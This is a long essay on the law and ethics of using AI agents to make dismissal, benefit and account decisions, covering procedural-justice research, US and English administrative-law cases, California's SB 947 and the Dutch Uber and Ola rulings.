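*Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, covers about 70,000 applicants for real customer-service jobs in the Philippines, some interviewed by an AI voice agent and others by a human recruiter. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, and when the company offered a choice, 78% picked the AI. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, which may be why these applicants seem much more relaxed about AI than the job seekers in Wang's experiment. People may accept an agent that gathers the facts while still wanting a person to apply the rule. These applicants also stood to gain a job, which probably made them more accepting than a worker facing dismissal would be.

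Attitudes can also shift with experience, and not always towards acceptance. In the RAND survey, 74% of people called the AI's benefit decision unfair if they had first read one bad story about an AI recruiter, compared with 65% if the recruiter in the story was human. Figures from 2021 or 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how claimants will react to agents in 2027, though people have wanted an explanation and a hearing across fifty years of very different procedures.

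### A hearing that changes nothing

Suppose an employer decides on Monday to dismiss the worker who was late. On Friday an agent opens a chat and invites the worker to explain. It asks a sensible question about the bus, summarises the answer correctly and thanks the worker for being open. The dismissal letter arrives an hour later, and nothing the worker typed could have stopped it.

The research suggests this might work. Students in the 1990 experiment preferred speaking too late over not speaking at all. Wang and colleagues cite Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people are far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustment is too small to improve them much. Greenberg's factory workers had no say over the pay cut at either plant, and the remorse that calmed them was partly scripted. Greenberg met both speakers beforehand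 to outline their talks and prepare key sentences for their notes. The charts showed a real shortage of money, but charts showing a fictional one might have had the same effect on theft.

People react badly when they realise that a consultation is a sham. In the 1970s, Robert Folger and colleagues described a "frustration effect": people who have had a say can end up more dissatisfied than people who had none, for instance after learning that others also think the result unfair. Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel studied "pseudo voice" in a Dutch healthcare organisation in 2012. Employees who thought that managers had no intention of considering their views spoke up less, and conflict among colleagues increased.

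This protection depends on people finding out that a hearing was dishonest. Workers at a works meeting watch it together and can compare notes afterwards. The agent talks to each worker in a separate chat, so a worker sees only one polite conversation and one dismissal, which is also what an honest hearing can look like. When a company president spends an hour and a half facing angry workers, the time is some sign that he takes them seriously. An agent's patience is weak evidence of good intentions because an hour of its time costs the employer almost nothing.

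Even if the worker can't test whether the hearing matters, the employer can, by running the agent again on the same file with different excuses. If a hospital letter, a cancelled bus and no excuse at all lead to dismissal every time, the hearing has no effect on the decision. A change in the result is weaker evidence that the hearing works, since the agent might be responding to the worker's eloquence.

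Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, considers the same danger in whole institutions. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. A system can perform well without earning that belief. For example, social media platforms gave people far more opportunity to publish, but still faced a revolt over who had given them the right to set the rules.

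Abiri argues that, to earn legitimacy, institutions should leave the rules for consequential AI to recognised public bodies, explain those rules in forms people already know how to use, and guarantee "a credible second look". The second look must be accessible, impartial and able to put things right. Abiri warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes policies and holds consultations that do not constrain what it does.

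Washing can succeed even on Abiri's own definition. Abiri cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which orderly legal forms made policies seem more legitimate to respondents, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This held for online censorship too, and signs of procedural fairness, such as a chance to be heard and respectful treatment, had an even larger effect. Abiri answers that empty forms lose their power once people recognise them as theatre. That may be true over decades of public politics, but it is little help to a worker who has just had a pleasant conversation with the agent.

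David Beetham, one of the political theorists on whom Abiri relies, offers a better answer. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he asked whether a power can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and objected to treating legitimacy as a matter of what they happen to believe. The late worker believes that a hearing ought to be able to affect the result, so the Friday chat fails Beetham's standard even if the worker feels satisfied.

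### Which kind of fairness an institution owes

The duty has to rest on actual fairness. A benefits office that wrongly stops a payment still owes the claimant the money and a proper examination of her case, even if its agent leaves her feeling well treated. If the office examines her case properly, it may have done everything it owed her even though she remains furious.

A duty to make people feel fairly treated would also give different people different rights for no good reason. In the RAND survey, 47% of women and 40% of men called the hiring process unfair, whoever made the decision, and people with little confidence in the courts judged it more harshly than those with more. An employer owes trusting and distrustful applicants equally careful decisions. The popular preference for human deciders is a good reason to ask what people think a machine would miss, but it does not prove that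 they have a right to a human decider.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a reason for the duty that does not depend on how anyone feels. Chen and colleagues quote his view that adjudication lets the affected person take part in a particular way, by "presenting proofs and reasoned arguments". He held that whatever destroys the meaning of that participation destroys the integrity of adjudication. The worker in the Friday chat presents an argument to something that cannot act on it, so by Fuller's standard the worker has not taken part. A private employer is not a court, and the law may not require it to hold a hearing. But by inviting the worker to explain, it implies that the explanation could affect the decision.

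How people feel still matters. Respect depends partly on how an institution speaks to someone, so rudeness is a fault even when the decision is correct. Complaints can also reveal defects. The participants who thought an algorithm would ignore context raised a concern that a designer could check. Greenberg's factory also shows that workers and employers can both be worse off when nobody explains a decision.

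When people feel fairly treated, mistakes can also go unnoticed. Workers who think their employer treated them well rarely sue, and nothing in the 2000 study suggests that this is true only of workers whose dismissals were lawful. An agent that is good at making people feel heard may therefore reduce justified complaints along with unjustified ones. If complaints fall after a benefits office introduces such an agent, the office should reopen a sample of unchallenged refusals before treating the drop as good news.

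## What reasons public bodies owe

A benefits office that stops someone's payments usually has to tell her why. Courts have settled much of the law on when the office must give its reasons and how good they have to be. A useful test of these rules is the case of the claimant whose payments an agent stopped overnight after it misread the note about her pain clinic.

### Why officials have to explain themselves

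Writing down the reason for a decision can change the decision. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. An official who writes "we stopped your payments because you left the pain clinic" seems committed to stopping payments to everyone who leaves a pain clinic. Most officials would see that this can't be right and ask why the claimant left. An AI agent can produce the same sentence without any official noticing what it implies.

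The claimant needs the reason so that she can respond. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) treats this as the purpose of the duty to give reasons, since people have to understand a decision before they can contest it. Judges need the reason too. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (Caputo, 2025) explains that courts can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record even where they can't judge whether the decision was correct. For example, a judge with no medical training can see that a note about attendance does not establish anything about pain.

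Jerry Mashaw, who studied the US disability system, argued that officials who exercise power over people without giving reasons treat them as objects to administer, not as people who can reason for themselves. On his view, officials owe people reasons even if nobody appeals.

An AI-written letter might serve some of these purposes but not others. A claimant could learn from it exactly what to dispute, even if no official had thought about her case.

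### Notice before the payments stop

The leading American case on timing is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice, with reasons, before it cut them off. They could ask a senior official to review the file and send a written statement, but they could not appear in person until the payments had stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had to hold a hearing before stopping payments, because ending welfare during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

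Under this ruling, recipients must receive detailed reasons in good time and be able to speak to the decision-maker and question adverse witnesses. The decision-maker must then state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it, but need not write a full legal opinion. The Court accepted the city's notice, which consisted of a letter and a conversation with a caseworker.

If the claimant's benefit is welfare of this kind, the overnight stop is plainly unlawful, and a chat window that opens the next morning does not make it lawful. A conversation with an agent before the stop is a harder case. The Court insisted on an oral hearing partly because many recipients could not write well and could not adapt a letter to what the official thought important. An agent that listens and asks follow-up questions could partly address that concern. But the Court also required an impartial decision-maker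 who had not taken part in the original decision, so an agency would struggle to defend a hearing in which the agent reviewed its own finding.

Disability insurance gets less protection under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain, and doctors later found that he also had diabetes. In 1972 the state agency wrote to him that it planned to end the payments. According to the letter, his diabetes was under control, his back movements were not severely limited, and his emotional problems no longer ruled out all work. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, but the agency still ended his benefits.

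The Court held that Eldridge was entitled to a hearing only after the payments stopped. Disability insurance did not depend on financial need, and most cases turned on medical reports, which the Court thought easier to assess on paper than a welfare recipient's credibility. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family slept in one bed.

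Although the government won, the case is of little help to an agency whose agent stops payments overnight. Eldridge had already seen the reasons and a summary of the evidence, and had a chance to answer them. The Court relied on those safeguards when it decided that he could wait for a hearing. The claimant in the clinic case had none of them, and a single letter would probably have let her correct the mistake.

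### What a hearing costs when an agent holds it

*Mathews* is best known for its three factors, which US courts still use to decide how much procedure the government owes before it takes something away:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

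The Court gave no formula, but the factors can be read as a cost-benefit test. Suppose extra hearings cost *C* in total and prevent *E* wrongful cut-offs, each of which would have done harm *H*. The hearings are worth holding if *E* × *H* is greater than *C*.

In 1976 the Court thought *C* would be substantial. It included the cost of the hearings and the benefits ineligible people would collect while they waited. The Court expected most people to ask for a hearing if their payments continued until it was held. An agent could reduce both costs because it can hold a hearing cheaply and almost immediately.

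Some invented figures show how much this could matter. An agency proposes to stop paying 1,000 people $50 a day each, and 50 of these proposals are wrong. Everyone asks for a hearing before the payments stop. Each hearing costs $400 with a human official and $20 with an AI agent. *H* covers only harm that back payments would not repair, such as eviction or missed medicine.

| Hearing before the cut-off | Cost of hearings | Payments to 950 ineligible people | Wrongful cut-offs prevented | Break-even harm per wrongful cut-off |
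|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human official, after 60 days | $400,000 | $2,850,000 | 30 | about $108,000 |
| Agent, after 2 days | $20,000 | $95,000 | 30 | about $3,800 |
| Agent, after 14 days | $20,000 | $665,000 | 30 | about $22,800 |
| Agent that repeats many of its mistakes, after 2 days | $20,000 | $95,000 | 10 | $11,500 |

Losing a home could easily cause more than $3,800 of harm, but few wrongful cut-offs would cause $108,000. On these figures, the government owes a hearing that it could reasonably have refused when only humans held hearings. The test has not changed, but the government has lost its best argument against the hearing. The Court had already suggested in *Goldberg* that states could limit the expense with prompt hearings and "skillful use of personnel and facilities".

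Most of the saving in the table comes from speed, and speed can hurt the claimant. She may not be able to get a letter about a closed clinic within two days. Fourteen days would give her a better chance, but would cost the agency much more in payments to other people. A sensible compromise would be to hear everyone quickly and give extra time to those who can name the evidence they still need to get.

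The last row shows a possible problem under the second factor. If the agent reads the clinic note the same way at the hearing, the hearing costs little but does little good. The agency might do better to spend some of its savings on human officials for disputed cases.

An agency that runs every case through the same AI agent could also measure its error rate better than the parties did in 1976, by having independent doctors recheck a random sample. The parties gave the Court reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% for appealed reconsideration decisions. Appeals are a poor guide to errors because many people with good cases never file one.

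Lower costs can also hurt claimants. If proposing to end a benefit costs almost nothing, an agency might review everyone every month, and people would have to defend the same benefit repeatedly. The Court also told judges to give "substantial weight" to administrators' good-faith views about what procedure is fair, so a judge might let the agency keep the savings.

Soon after the decision, Mashaw made the deeper objection that the three factors concentrate on accuracy and cost and neglect other values, such as dignity. Under the formula, if an agent never made a mistake, *E* would be zero and the agency would owe no hearing, however little it cost. The claimant could still reasonably want to know why her income had stopped.

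### Reasons an agency cannot replace in court

Suppose the claimant sues and proves that the clinic closed. The agency's lawyers ask the agent to search her file again, and it finds a surgeon's letter suggesting that she can sit comfortably for hours. The lawyers then argue that she was fit for work all along.

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), US courts should refuse to uphold a federal agency's decision on a ground the agency did not rely on when it made the decision. Managers of a utility holding company had bought its shares while the Commission, which regulates US securities, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let those shares convert on the same terms as everyone else's, relying on court-made rules about trustees. The Court found that those rules did not support the order. The Commission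 then defended the order by citing its expertise in reorganisations, but the Court would not consider that ground because the Commission had not acted on it.

Judges are stricter with agencies than with other institutions. Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that they uphold statutes for reasons Congress never gave, and affirm lower courts that reached the right result for the wrong reason. The Supreme Court restated the stricter rule for agencies in 2020. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that an agency may elaborate on its original reason but may not add a new one, partly because people should not have to respond to reasons that keep changing.

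This rule matters more when an agency uses an AI agent. A human lawyer looking for a better reason for a decision has to spend time reading the file. An AI agent can search thousands of pages in minutes and write a persuasive defence of whatever the agency has already done.

But under *Chenery*, the claimant may win only a fresh decision. After the Commission lost in 1943, it reconsidered the case, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. A benefits agency could likewise run its agent again and send a second refusal that same afternoon, based on the surgeon's letter. The claimant would at least know which evidence to answer.

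### Reasons that do not fit, and reasons that are not real

In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained how good an agency's reasoning has to be. The case concerned a federal rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The road safety agency cancelled the rule because it thought drivers would detach the belts. The Court said this did not justify giving up on airbags, which the agency had not discussed. An agency has to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

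The Court also said that a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted the evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise. In the clinic case, the agency ignored an important part of the problem because it never established why the claimant had stopped attending. If it had also considered the cost of her benefit, it would probably have relied on a forbidden factor.

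*State Farm* concerned a general rule. When US courts review individual Social Security decisions, they ask whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings, which raises a similar question about the clinic note. The future of the wider duty is less certain. Pierce (2026) writes in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that courts have applied the duty for over a century but now have to choose between a textual and a pragmatic approach.

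Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, apply the *State Farm* list to language models. A model that loses track of a long file may ignore something important, and one that invents facts will contradict the evidence. They argue that an agency must be able to explain how it chose and prompted a model, how it checked the results, and why it trusts them. They discuss the drafting of regulations, including a DOGE proposal that gave a human 12 minutes to review each AI-written plan to repeal a rule. The argument applies at least as well to benefit decisions, where an official may have even less time per case.

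An agency can also give a reason that fits the evidence but is not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the census to ask about citizenship and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The documents showed that Ross had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before Ross could have supported the question, but sent the decision back because his stated reason was "contrived".

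Suppose managers tell an AI agent to cut a benefits caseload by 10%, and it writes a plausible medical reason for each person it removes. Many of the letters might pass review under *State Farm* if a judge read them one at a time. The reasons are contrived because of the managers' instruction, which a claimant cannot see from a single letter. Courts do not usually look beyond an agency's own record without strong grounds, and the humanities grant holders learned about the use of ChatGPT only after a judge ordered a fuller search. But if the agency keeps its instructions to the agent, a hidden target could be easier to prove than one that officials agreed on only in conversation.

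### Fairness in English law

English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but courts often find that the circumstances of a case create one. In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993), prisoners serving life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had set their minimum time in prison. The House of Lords held that fairness entitled them to reasons. Lord Mustill observed that people can't usually argue their case effectively unless they know the gist of the case against them. Without reasons, the prisoners also couldn't tell whether the Home Secretary had made an error that a court could correct.

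A British benefits claimant would normally start with the social security regulations, which provide for written reasons, and could turn to *Doody* where the regulations leave a gap. The claimant whose clinic closed has a strong argument under either, because she could not have known that her attendance at the clinic counted against her.

English judges are also wary of late explanations. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a council refused to house a family because it did not accept their account of harassment at their previous home. An officer later told the court that the real reason was that the family could reasonably have stayed there despite any harassment. The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on this new reason.

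According to *Record Sufficiency*, the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe distinguishes, much as Kiener does, between explaining how an AI system produced a result and giving the public body's reasons for its decision. Cobbe also suggests that the law may need a way for a named official to show that they did more than adopt the system's output.

EU institutions have a broader duty, because the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights require them to give reasons for their decisions.

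### One refusal, two notices

Adequate reasons can be short. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning case, Lord Brown said that reasons must be intelligible and must let the reader understand how the decision-maker resolved the main disputed issues. A practical test for a benefits notice is whether the claimant could point to the sentence she thinks is wrong and say what evidence would disprove it.

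Here is a notice that fails:

> We have reviewed your claim and determined that you no longer meet the eligibility criteria for disability benefit. We carefully considered all available evidence. Your payments have ended. You have the right to appeal.

Every sentence in it might be true, but the claimant could only reply that she is still ill. The next notice concerns the same decision:

> We plan to stop your disability benefit on 1 June because we think you can now do seated work. Our main evidence is your doctor's note of 3 March, which says that you no longer attend the pain clinic. We took this to mean that your pain has improved. You told us on your form of 10 February that it had not, but we gave the note more weight because it is more recent. If you stopped attending for another reason, please tell us by 20 May. A letter from your doctor or the clinic would help. We will not stop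 your payments before we have considered your reply. Maria Lopez is responsible for this decision and can change it. Her number is below.

The claimant can answer this notice in one sentence because it identifies the finding, the evidence and the step between them, and states that some evidence pointed the other way. The notice might also have prevented the mistake, since an official who had to approve the words "we took this to mean that your pain has improved" would have a good chance of noticing how weak that step was.

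The second notice is useful only if it gives the real reason for the decision. A specific but false reason would be worse than the vague letter, because the claimant would spend her time collecting evidence about the wrong thing. The duty to give reasons therefore depends heavily on whether an agent can report its real reasons, which is a technical question.

An agency could build some safeguards into the agent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to design AI systems that follow legal rules. For benefits, the software could block any cut-off until a notice lists the evidence and the reply deadline. *Administrative Decision-Making with Generative AI* (2026) recommends that agencies have models retrieve source documents and adopt formal procedures for verifying what the models write. These steps would catch a doctor's note that the model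 invented, but they would not catch a bad inference from a real note.

### Better letters, or nobody behind them

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues for AI-written reasons. Many refused claimants get only a form letter that cites obscure criteria, because agencies can't afford to have staff explain each case. A language model with access to the file could write these explanations cheaply. In Caputo's sample letter, the agency explains that the medical evidence did not rule out sedentary work, lists jobs the person could still do, and identifies what an appeal would need to prove. The same system could guide people without lawyers through appeal deadlines and steps. Caputo connects this to *Mathews*, because claimants who understand a refusal are more likely to spot a mistake in it.

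Caputo recognises that an agency could use such letters to discourage appeals with reasons it made up afterwards, but replies that human officials can do this too and that judges can't see into their minds either. That is fair, but one instruction to an agent can distort every letter it writes, whereas a dishonest official can distort only their own.

Caputo proposes that courts adopt "deference to audit". An agency would document, test and monitor its AI system and have it independently verified. Judges would then presume that the technical side of the agency's decisions was reasonable. An audit might well reveal that the agent treats every missed appointment as a recovery, a pattern no single appeal would show. But an agent that is right 97% of the time is still wrong about some people, and a claimant can't learn from the audit whether she is one of them. Caputo would let people challenge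 specific flaws in a system, but a claimant with no income and only one letter to go on would struggle to find them. She needs the reasons for the decision in her own case as well as the audit.

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) argues that in many cases a human has to do the reasoning and respond to the affected person's arguments. Its main example is a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI system draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. The department expected to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it. Pasquale worries that referees will approve plausible drafts to keep up their output. Experts quoted in the press added that a court could not substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so it might have to leave a careless approval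 in place.

Pasquale finds a legal basis for this concern in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a planned bridge and a site that Aboriginal women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to what people had actually said. By that standard, a referee who reads only an AI summary of the hearing has not considered the claim. But the judges were interpreting one statute, and a minister deciding about a bridge has more time than a referee with a full day's list. Pasquale accepts that ministers need not read every page of a huge file, and that software can handle simple, low-stakes matters such as fishing licences if people can appeal to a human.

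Pasquale also argues that a language model can't stand in for a law clerk because it only predicts the next word. This is the weakest part of the case, because how a system generates text does not settle whether the reasoning in that text is sound. A model's draft could well include the point that leaving a clinic does not prove recovery. Pasquale is more convincing about the referee, who can sign a well-reasoned draft without having thought about it.

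Other writers take positions between the two. Pesch, in *Potentials and challenges of large language models*, accepts that AI-written reasons can satisfy an authority's duty in some circumstances, but wants systems that officials can effectively oversee. The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* warns that models can sound confident when they are wrong, while the law requires actual reasoning. This is a particular problem in refusal letters, because a claimant may give up on a good case if the letter sounds certain.

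Caputo is mostly concerned with whether the claimant can understand and answer the decision, and Pasquale with whether an official has thought about it. An accurate AI-written letter can help the claimant understand and answer the decision even if no official has read the letter. Whether an official thinks about the decision depends on how the agency uses the time it saves. If the agent drafts the ruling, a Nevada referee could spend an hour on the evidence and still finish two hours early. In five minutes, the referee can check that the draft cites the right rule, but probably can't find out why someone stopped going to a clinic.

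## What private employers, platforms and banks owe

*Goldberg*, *Chenery* and *Doody* bind public bodies. They do not require a shop to hold a hearing before it dismisses a worker for repeated lateness, or a bank to explain why it closed an account over suspected fraud. Private institutions' duties come from contracts and particular statutes, some of which are so new that courts have had little chance to interpret them.

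### Where administrative law stops

Two US Supreme Court cases about household bills show that a customer's right to due process can depend on who owns the utility. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), a private company in Pennsylvania cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity over unpaid bills. She argued that the Constitution entitled her to notice and a hearing first. Although the state regulated the company closely and she could hardly buy electricity elsewhere, the Court held that due process did not apply because the company's decision was not the state's. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Court held that a city-owned utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before cutting off their supply.

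Like Jackson, most American workers are employed "at will", so either side can end the employment at any time for almost any reason or none. A statute may forbid a particular reason, such as race or retaliation, and a contract may promise more. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal after a probation period. An old Missouri law requires many employers to give dismissed workers a letter truthfully stating the cause if they ask for one. Elsewhere an employer can usually let an AI agent choose whom to dismiss, and need not explain the choice, as long as it breaks no other law. Banks and platforms get similar freedom from their standard terms, which customers accept without negotiating.

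English judges have brought some public-law standards into contracts. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared from a tanker. His contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in BP's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP concluded that he had killed himself. The Supreme Court rejected that conclusion by three to two, because an employer with this kind of power must form its opinion rationally and consider the relevant factors. An employer that left the question to an AI agent might struggle to show that it had formed an opinion.

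### Decisions people cannot walk away from

The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to bad treatment by leaving or complaining. A benefits claimant cannot take her claim to a rival welfare office, which is one reason the state owes her an explanation. The same reasoning extends to private decisions that people can't easily escape. Someone without a bank account may have trouble receiving wages or paying rent, and other banks may be wary of a customer whose account was closed over suspected fraud. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations from powerful institutions to look after their own interests within them.

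AI agents could make it less useful for a worker to leave an employer. Most agents run on models from the same three companies, so several employers may use one model to judge the same work history and may all make the same mistake.

Richard Epstein argued in *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (1984) that employers should be able to dismiss workers without a trial, since workers can quit without explaining themselves. An employer who dismisses people on a whim loses trained staff and gets a bad name, which Epstein thought a cheaper check than litigation. His argument is more convincing for a restaurant with four employees than for a warehouse with four hundred, where dismissing one worker hurts that worker badly but barely affects the company.

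Cost is a more practical objection. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on automated dismissals, records a business coalition's warning that "any misstep would lead to costly litigation for even the smallest of employers". An agent can write a letter for almost nothing, but someone still has to check it, and a specific reason gives a lawyer something to challenge. However, since the 1970s, American lenders that refuse credit have had to give their specific main reasons, and cannot just say that the applicant failed their internal standards. Lenders have continued to operate under this rule, though that does not prove that every small employer could do the same.

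Companies also want to keep their methods secret from competitors and cheats. If a bank tells customers that its agent flags three transfers above £1,300 within 48 hours, fraudsters will know to make only two. But the bank could often identify the transfer that concerned it without revealing the threshold. An honest customer can explain a payment of £4,000 on 3 May without knowing the rule that flagged it.

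A sensible duty would therefore increase with the harm a decision causes and with how hard it is for the affected person to go elsewhere. Legislators have mostly based duties on the sector or on how much software contributed to the decision.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. HR Dive reported that he thought that version imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using harmless tools. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, no other US state forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone.

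The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, also regulates employers who rely "primarily" on such a system. They must direct a human to corroborate the decision. They may not use the system's output if they can't corroborate it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. When they tell an employee about the dismissal, they must also provide a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. It must also name a human contact and explain both the right to ask about the data and the ban on retaliation.

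The employer does not have to put the reason in the notice. A worker dismissed for lateness could receive a lawful notice that never mentions lateness. The worker can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. That description might reveal the problem, but it could also list timesheets, messages and sick leave without showing which of them led to the dismissal.

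Legislators weakened the bill considerably over the summer. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) tracks the changes between drafts, and the Assembly committee's analysis describes the June version.

| | Draft of June 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Human reviewer's task | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision, if need be from the system's own data |
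| Data on request | A copy of the latest 12 months, with the system's output and the vendor's name | A description of the employee's data |
| Lawsuits by workers | Yes, for damages | No express right |

The law does not cover every automated dismissal either. As enacted, it covers systems derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, and excludes "identity and access management tools". Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, supported it with a case that is evidently Ibrahim Diallo's. The law might not have helped Diallo, because the systems that removed him had no AI and worked largely by cancelling his access.

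### What it means to rely "primarily"

The act does not define "primarily". Suppose an agent monitors 400 warehouse workers and flags ten of them for low output. A manager spends a day on each case, talks to the workers and dismisses two. Neither would have lost their job without the agent's flag, so in one sense the employer relied on it heavily. But the act concerns reliance on an output "to make" the decision, and the manager made it on other evidence, so a court would probably find that the employer did not primarily rely on the agent. That reading would leave a gap if the agent had picked those ten because of their pay.

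Amazon's practice in the 2010s is a harder test. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors", according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and pointed out that supervisors could override the process. If nobody looks at a dismissal before it takes effect, the employer should still be in breach of the ban on sole reliance, even if a supervisor could have overridden the system. But if a supervisor glances at the productivity figure and confirms it, the employer can say that it relied on the system primarily rather than solely, and that the glance was the corroboration.

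Whether that is enough depends on what corroboration requires. The reviewer may use the same data as the system. If the system mistakenly used another worker's timesheets, checking them again will confirm the mistake. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product and witness interviews. That is good advice, but the act lists these only as examples of evidence the reviewer may use.

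Corroborating a decision is also easier than making one. The reviewer can confirm that the worker was late 17 times without considering whether a cancelled bus was a good excuse or whether a warning would have been enough. So the decision could comply with the act and still have no author, because nobody judged whether the lateness justified dismissal.

Employers will also be the first to judge whether they relied primarily on an agent. An employer that decides it did not will send no notice, and the worker may never suspect that there is anything to challenge. The act partly compensates by shifting the burden of proof once someone has shown that an automated system was involved. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the clause is carelessly drafted. It applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", a phrase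 apparently left over from an earlier draft, though the clause later mentions termination. Some employer will probably argue that the burden therefore never shifts in a dismissal case, even though that reading would defeat the clause's obvious purpose.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer skipped every review and the state caught one case in twenty, the expected penalty would be $25 per dismissal, less than an hour of a manager's time costs. The other remedies are more serious. California's Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief while investigating, and the commissioner or a public prosecutor can go to court for punitive damages and legal fees. CDF Labor Law expects reinstatement to be available too. A union can waive the whole act in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

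### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

SB 947 covers only employees, so it does not protect ride-hailing drivers classified as self-employed. Drivers in Europe have relied on data protection law instead. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone that seriously affect someone. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

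Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola sued in Amsterdam. In March 2021 the district court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as a first for the Netherlands. But the court accepted Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed the fraud cases that led to deactivations.

The drivers won much more on appeal in April 2023. Uber had told four of them that it was permanently closing their accounts for fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that only one of the four messages described the alleged behaviour. Uber said a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, nobody had contacted the drivers in person or heard their side, and Uber could not show that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court therefore treated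 the deactivations as automated decisions. A company that approves an AI agent's proposals in bulk would likewise need evidence of what its reviewers did.

The appeal court took a broad view of which decisions met the test. They included assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores" (Lomas, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*, 2023). The court rejected the companies' argument that disclosure would expose trade secrets and weaken their security. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

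The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million over automatic deactivations. *Automated decisions*, by CNIL, the French regulator that assisted, says the Dutch authority found that no human intervened when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. VinciWorks reports that the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber plans to appeal. The fine is a little under 2% of Uber's 2025 turnover, as given in Cripps' *Uber's €825 million fine*, and about half the legal maximum. At $500 per violation, an employer would have to break SB 947 well over a million times to owe as much.

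### The Platform Work Directive

The drivers had to prove that Uber's human review was only a formality before they could use Article 22. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, removes most of that difficulty for people who work through apps. Its rules on explanation cover any decision that an automated system has "taken or supported", so a driver need not show that the system was the main influence. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or end someone's account or contract.

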